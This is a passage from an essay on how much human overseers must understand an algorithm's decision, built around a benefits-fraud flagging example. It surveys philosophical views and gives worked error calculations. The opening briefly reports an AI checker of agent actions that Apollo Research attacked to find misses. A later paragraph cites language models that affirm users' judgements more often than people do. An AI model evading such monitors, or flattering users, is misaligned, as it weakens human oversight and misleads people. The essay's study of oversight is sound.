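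Finally, another AI system could check the agent's work without getting tired. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did equally well in long and short sessions. But a checker good at spotting dangerous commands may be poor at noticing missing facts, as most of the checkers of medical notes were. People would need to verify its error rates, including how often it stops correct work, on cases with known answers. Outside testing also helps. The safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check, and after Anthropic strengthened it, the share of those attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

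The office must also know what the checker sees. A checker that receives only the agent's summary can't discover the landlord any more than the officer can, so it needs the original records and the log of the agent's actions. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live computer systems. Stopping someone's whole income is at least as serious, and the officer reviewing that decision would need the same records and log.

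## Must the overseer understand the basis of a decision, or is a reliable system enough?

Checking an agent's decision against the original records and the log is slow, and some philosophers doubt that it is necessary. People rely on many things they don't understand, such as painkillers, because they have a good track record. If a benefits system's track record were good enough, an officer might help claimants more by leaving its decisions alone.

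### An argument for the demanding standard

One can argue as follows that an overseer needs access to what a decision rests on:

1. Meaningful oversight must be able to change the outcome for the right reasons.
2. An overseer can do this only if she can tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. To tell them apart in a single case, she needs access to the basis of that case.
4. So meaningful oversight of single decisions requires the practical ability to reconstruct, compare and assess what they rest on, and to contest the result.

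Parts of the view that an overseer must understand the basis of a decision have wide support. Sterz and colleagues make epistemic access a condition of effective oversight, and Babushkina argues that anyone who decides responsibly with the help of AI is obliged to evaluate the reasons for acting.

The first premise excludes an officer who reverses flags at random, since she changes outcomes for no reason. It also excludes policies that may improve results without anyone judging a claim, such as clearing every low-scoring flag. Someone who cares only about results can therefore reject the premise and ask for effective oversight, whether or not it is meaningful. The premise is plausible where the overseer is supposed to correct decisions, explain them or answer for them.

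The second premise is sound if "good" covers more than accuracy. Suppose a claimant failed to declare two days' pay because she was in hospital when the form was due. The flag is accurate, but an officer may have good reason not to treat the omission as fraud. An overseer can also tell good outputs from bad ones by group. The analyst who knows that 40% of the flags on people who have recently moved are wrong has good reason to suspend those flags, even if she can't say which ones are wrong.

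The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose the office buys a second system that picks out 50 of the 1,000 flags as probably wrong, and it is right about 45 of them. An officer who clears those 50 without opening a file leaves 60 errors, while the careful officer who reads every file leaves 68. The first officer has separated good flags from bad ones, case by case, without access to their basis. A defender of the premise could reply that the second system did the separating. But then the officer needs a reason to trust that system, and its record may be the only reason she has.

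The premise also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Reviewers with independent evidence can correct scores they can't reconstruct, as they did at the child-protection hotline. They need to reconstruct an output only when it is the main evidence, as the Houston teachers' scores were.

### Relying on a track record

According to *reliabilism*, a philosophical theory, a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain why it is true. Alex John London (2019) and Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) have defended similar views about medical AI. London compares medical AI with drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, a benefits office should spend money on testing its system before spending any on explaining it.

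Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, contrasts this with reflective justification, in which people grasp the grounds for what they believe. Hila accepts that societies need both, since nobody can check everything. But reliable answers could give people less reason to understand, until too few of them can check the answers. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar "Capability–Comprehension Gap", in which people perform better with AI while their understanding gets worse. They argue that overseers must keep a minimum level of understanding. These are good reasons for an office to maintain its staff's skills, but they don't show that an officer would be wrong to trust a reliable flag today.

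A more immediate problem is that a track record covers a group of cases, and the case at hand may not belong to that group. Babushkina illustrates this with a version of the wolf classifier that was really detecting snow. Someone wants to adopt an animal only if it is a dog, but she can't see it and has to rely on the classifier's percentage alone. She doesn't know that the advertised success rate, though real, holds only for photographs composed like those in the original set.

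The benefits system's record can mislead in the same way. The system is right about 90% of the people it flags, but only 60% of the flagged people who have recently moved. The man with the returned rental deposit has recently moved, so an officer who relies on the 90% figure overestimates how likely he is to have committed fraud. She has to know whether his case resembles the ones the office has tested. This is less than understanding the basis of the flag, because she needs to know that he moved but not how the system weighs a move. But if she narrows the group further, to people who moved and had a deposit returned, there may be too few past cases to show how often the system is right, and then she needs his file.

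Someone also has to establish the system's track record. The office can learn that 10% of its flags are wrong only by thoroughly investigating a sample of claims and comparing the flags with the findings. Relying on a tested system therefore still requires people who can assess claims and make that comparison, but only for the sample.

How accurate a system must be depends on what happens to the people it flags. If its flags are right nine times in ten, it may be good enough for deciding whom to ask for payslips. But if the office stops the income of everyone flagged, it takes money from 100 honest claimants for every 1,000 people flagged.

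### Do people face a lower standard?

John Zerilli and three co-authors worry that critics hold automated decisions to "an unrealistically high standard". In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they argue that people are opaque too. A loan officer may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later cite the applicant's income as the reason. When officials give reasons, they usually name a few factors and say little about the mental process behind the decision. Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation, but they think an everyday explanation of this kind should be enough for a machine too. Requiring that people can inspect its inner workings could rule out systems that make better decisions.

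People seem to expect more openness from machines than from humans. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (summarised by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that AI can be as transparent as a person, but denies that this makes it equally acceptable. The hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable, similar from one person to the next, and relatively safe, while AI systems change quickly and differ widely. Hill argues that people will go on discriminating in predictable ways, whereas an AI system may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways.

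Hill gives no measurements, and people are less uniform than the argument suggests. Duolingo's proctors, for example, treated baseless alerts very differently depending on where the candidate came from. But an experienced supervisor has some idea of the mistakes a tired officer makes, and would be much less likely to guess that a classifier was relying on snow. Some faults, such as the hotline's faulty database queries, lie in technical details that no ordinary statement of reasons would mention. In a later paper, Zerilli accepts that the kind of explanation people give for their own actions will often be enough to judge an automated decision, but that a deeper one is sometimes necessary.

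The double-standard objection is strongest against a duty to reconstruct. It has little force against comparing and assessing, because offices already check human decisions this way. A supervisor who doubts an officer's decision checks whether the evidence in the file supports it, and she can do the same with a flag. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) make the related argument in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend less on transparency than on whether an algorithm can help people understand why its decision is correct. An office that tells the man his deposit added 40 points has been transparent, but to justify stopping his income, it would have to show that the money was undeclared pay. It can't do that, because the money came from his landlord.

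### Committing in advance to defer

Someone who can read the whole file may still be a bad judge of when to overrule the system. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, a talk based on joint work, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the AI's advice when it would help them most. Himmelreich argues that decision-makers who know they have this weakness should commit themselves in advance to follow the AI. If they don't, others may make the commitment for them.

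Whether this would help the benefits office depends on how often its officer misjudges difficulty. Suppose she feels sure that 100 of the flags are wrong and reverses them. Her reversals are right nine times in ten when the claim really is easy, but only two times in ten when it just seems easy. If 30 of the claims are easy and 70 only seem so, she corrects 41 errors and makes 59 new ones, so she should have left all the flags alone. If the split is 50 and 50, she corrects 55 errors and makes 45, so her reversals help the office.

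The harm done by each kind of mistake matters too. If a wrongful suspension is five times as bad as a missed fraud, her 41 correct reversals prevent 205 units of harm and her 59 mistakes cause 59. She should then make all 100 reversals even in the less favourable case. Himmelreich claims only that people should be out of the loop in some situations. To find those situations, the office would have to test its officers and its system on claims with known answers and see where the officers do worse.

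As systems improve, such situations will become more common. Suppose the officer always reverses half of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. If 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong, about a quarter of her reversals are mistakes. If 20 are wrong, about two-thirds of her reversals are mistakes, and if only five are wrong, nearly nine in ten are.

Even a better system's errors may be concentrated among unusual people. Suppose 12 of the 20 wrong flags concern the 150 claimants who have recently moved. The office could review every claim, only those 150 people's claims, or none.

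| Claims reviewed | Honest claimants cleared | Fraudulent claims cleared | Total errors | Damage if a wrongful suspension counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| The 150 from people who have moved | 6 | about 3 | about 17 | about 73 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | about 20 | about 30 | about 70 |

If all errors count equally, reviewing every case does more harm than good, and reviewing only the 150 helps slightly. If wrongful suspensions count five times as much as other errors, reviewing only the 150 gives roughly nine-tenths of the benefit of reviewing every case. A highly reliable system is therefore a reason to choose more carefully which cases people examine. The officer still needs the files for those cases, and the office needs to know which group to send her.

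### What the affected person is owed

These calculations treat a decision as good if it gets the right result. Some philosophers think the people affected are owed more. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, Seth Lazar argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. A benefits office with a very low error rate still exercises such power over everyone it flags, and people whose income it stops can't learn the reason from that rate.

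Others appeal to individual justice, the idea that officials should judge each case on its own merits. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that individual justice rules out generalising from earlier cases, so only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) describes the idea as the claim that people deserve to be treated as unique individuals. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, sees a conflict between this commitment and predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in whole populations.

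People also generalise. The officer accepts the landlord's payment as an innocent explanation partly because she knows how rental deposits usually work. But she can also consider facts that nobody anticipated when they chose the system's inputs, such as the landlord's name, which the fraud system has no input for. An AI assistant that reads the whole file could use the name too, so the difference in flexibility between people and machines is smaller than it was with older scoring systems.

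Binns also warns that people may apply human judgement unevenly. If one claimant's officer reads the file and another's only glances at the score, only the first claimant gets individual justice. An office that wants to provide individual justice has to give every officer time to compare and assess, but it doesn't have to teach them how the system calculated each score.

It is less clear whether people have a right to this treatment. Huq (2020) notes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European law has accepted such a right and American law is moving towards it, although no jurisdiction has defined it precisely.

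The claimant may instead have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh's *The right to explanation* bases this right on people's interest in being able to speak up for themselves within powerful institutions they can't avoid. This means being able to influence the rules, follow them, and hold officials to account for mistakes. To do that, people need to know the relevant rules and the reasons for them, but usually not how a system produced a particular output.

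A general explanation of how a system works can help people correct its mistakes. For example, an Australian system for detecting overpaid benefits spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would calculate that she was earning $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and send her a debt notice. According to *The Right to Explanation*, public campaigns that explained this method allowed people to correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

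Many people would still struggle to use such information, so Vredenburgh proposes giving them free access to experts and advocates. An advocate who sees many claims can notice patterns that no single claimant could. Under the proposal, an institution that imposes serious harms or decides entitlements also may not use a procedure, however accurate, that is so opaque that people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

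Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that in most cases there is no such right, because an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or a worse way to secure what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right. The benefits office example supports their view, since an officer with the bank record can clear the man without any explanation of his score. But if the bank record is missing, the office still has to tell him what it suspects, even if explaining the algorithm would add little.

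### Moving the burden to institutions

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks an agency should have to justify relying on both the officer and the system before it uses either, whereas much of this debate assumes a choice between them. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), he collected 41 policy texts, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Of these, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input.

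None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three common elements. People must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. These requirements are close to the demanding standard, and Green objects that most people can't meet them. He cites evidence that people often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse, that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that automation bias persists after training. For example, police in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

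A Wisconsin case shows how a duty of oversight can become circular. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

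He also objects that promises of human oversight make bad systems look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. Even perfect reviewers wouldn't fix a system that violates people's rights when it works as intended.

Green would therefore require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It could largely automate decisions that need little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy, but should leave decisions that need a lot of discretion to people if the algorithm isn't. For cases in between, the agency would need evidence that people decide better with the algorithm than without it. It would test this first with members of the public, then with practitioners, and would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected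 body would also have to approve the agency's report. Green models this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Later evidence suggests that Green is somewhat too pessimistic about reviewers. Duolingo's proctors caught more baseless alerts after the company changed their instructions, and Green acknowledges that the hotline staff corrected many errors. But these exceptions strengthen the case for testing, because an office can't tell in advance whether its officers will perform like the hotline staff or like the students who ignored accurate gauges.

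An institution can also plan for failures by its overseers. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. In AI oversight, this *institutionalised distrust* means assuming that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An office would have to justify its arrangements, publish how they work, have several people make important decisions, and give claimants a way to hold it to account. It could also rotate its auditors to stop them becoming too close to the supplier, although new auditors would know less about the system.

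Group decisions show the limits of this approach. Suppose three officers, each as accurate as the careful officer who leaves 68 errors, read every file and decide by majority. If their mistakes are unrelated, they leave about 63 errors but take about 250 hours instead of 83. More votes can compensate for a careless or biased officer, but not for a document missing from the file.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals learn to oversee a system through their relationships with each other, with its developers and with the people affected by their decisions. AI may weaken these relationships. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and warns that professionals who get used to this may consult colleagues less and tolerate criticism less well. In the benefits office, an officer who mentions a returned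 deposit to a colleague may discover that both of them have seen several. A supplier's engineer who spends a week with them may learn why a change of address is weak evidence of fraud. Banks doesn't test whether such contact improves oversight.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy* likewise favours building oversight into the structure of an organisation over asking people to approve outputs as they arrive. All these proposals still require people to reconstruct, compare and assess, but they divide these tasks among more people and often apply them to a sample. Suppose the benefits office thoroughly investigates 200 flags before it relies on the system. About 30 would concern people who had recently moved, and about 12 of those would be wrong, compared with about eight of the other 170. That difference is enough to reveal the problem, but only if the investigators can compare each flag with independent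 evidence and judge whether that evidence proves fraud. Analysts then have to reconstruct why the system treats a move as suspicious.

Regulators and the public need a different kind of information. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, propose explaining what a system is for and measuring how far it achieves that goal. An elected council could use this information to decide whether the fraud system should exist. It wouldn't help an officer decide what to do about the man with the deposit, whose case may not be among those measured.

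### Which purposes depend on the single case?

Whether the overseer must understand an individual decision depends on why the overseer is there. In the table, "the case" means evidence about the claimant, and "the output" means how the system reached its result.

| Purpose | Must someone understand the case? | Must someone reconstruct the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a wrong decision about one person | Usually, with some evidence from outside the system | Only if the output is the main evidence |
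| Take account of someone's circumstances | Yes, including what they say about them | No |
| Give reasons for a decision | Yes | As far as the output influenced the decision |
| Answer for a decision | Yes, if the person made or approved it | In general terms |
| Find and repair a recurring fault | In a sample of cases | Yes, for the analysts who repair it |
| Decide whether to use a system | In the cases used to test it | In general terms |
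| Stop a failing system | No, if there is a reliable sign of failure | No |
| Slow the process down | No | No |

The entry for correcting a decision includes "usually" because a well-tested second system could sometimes find the errors instead. The next three purposes have no such substitute. An office with good evidence that its system makes fewer mistakes than its officers may reasonably stop reviewing most claims. But it can't then tell a claimant that an officer considered his circumstances, or ask an officer who never saw his file to answer for the decision. The people who chose to rely on the system's record would have to answer for the decision instead.
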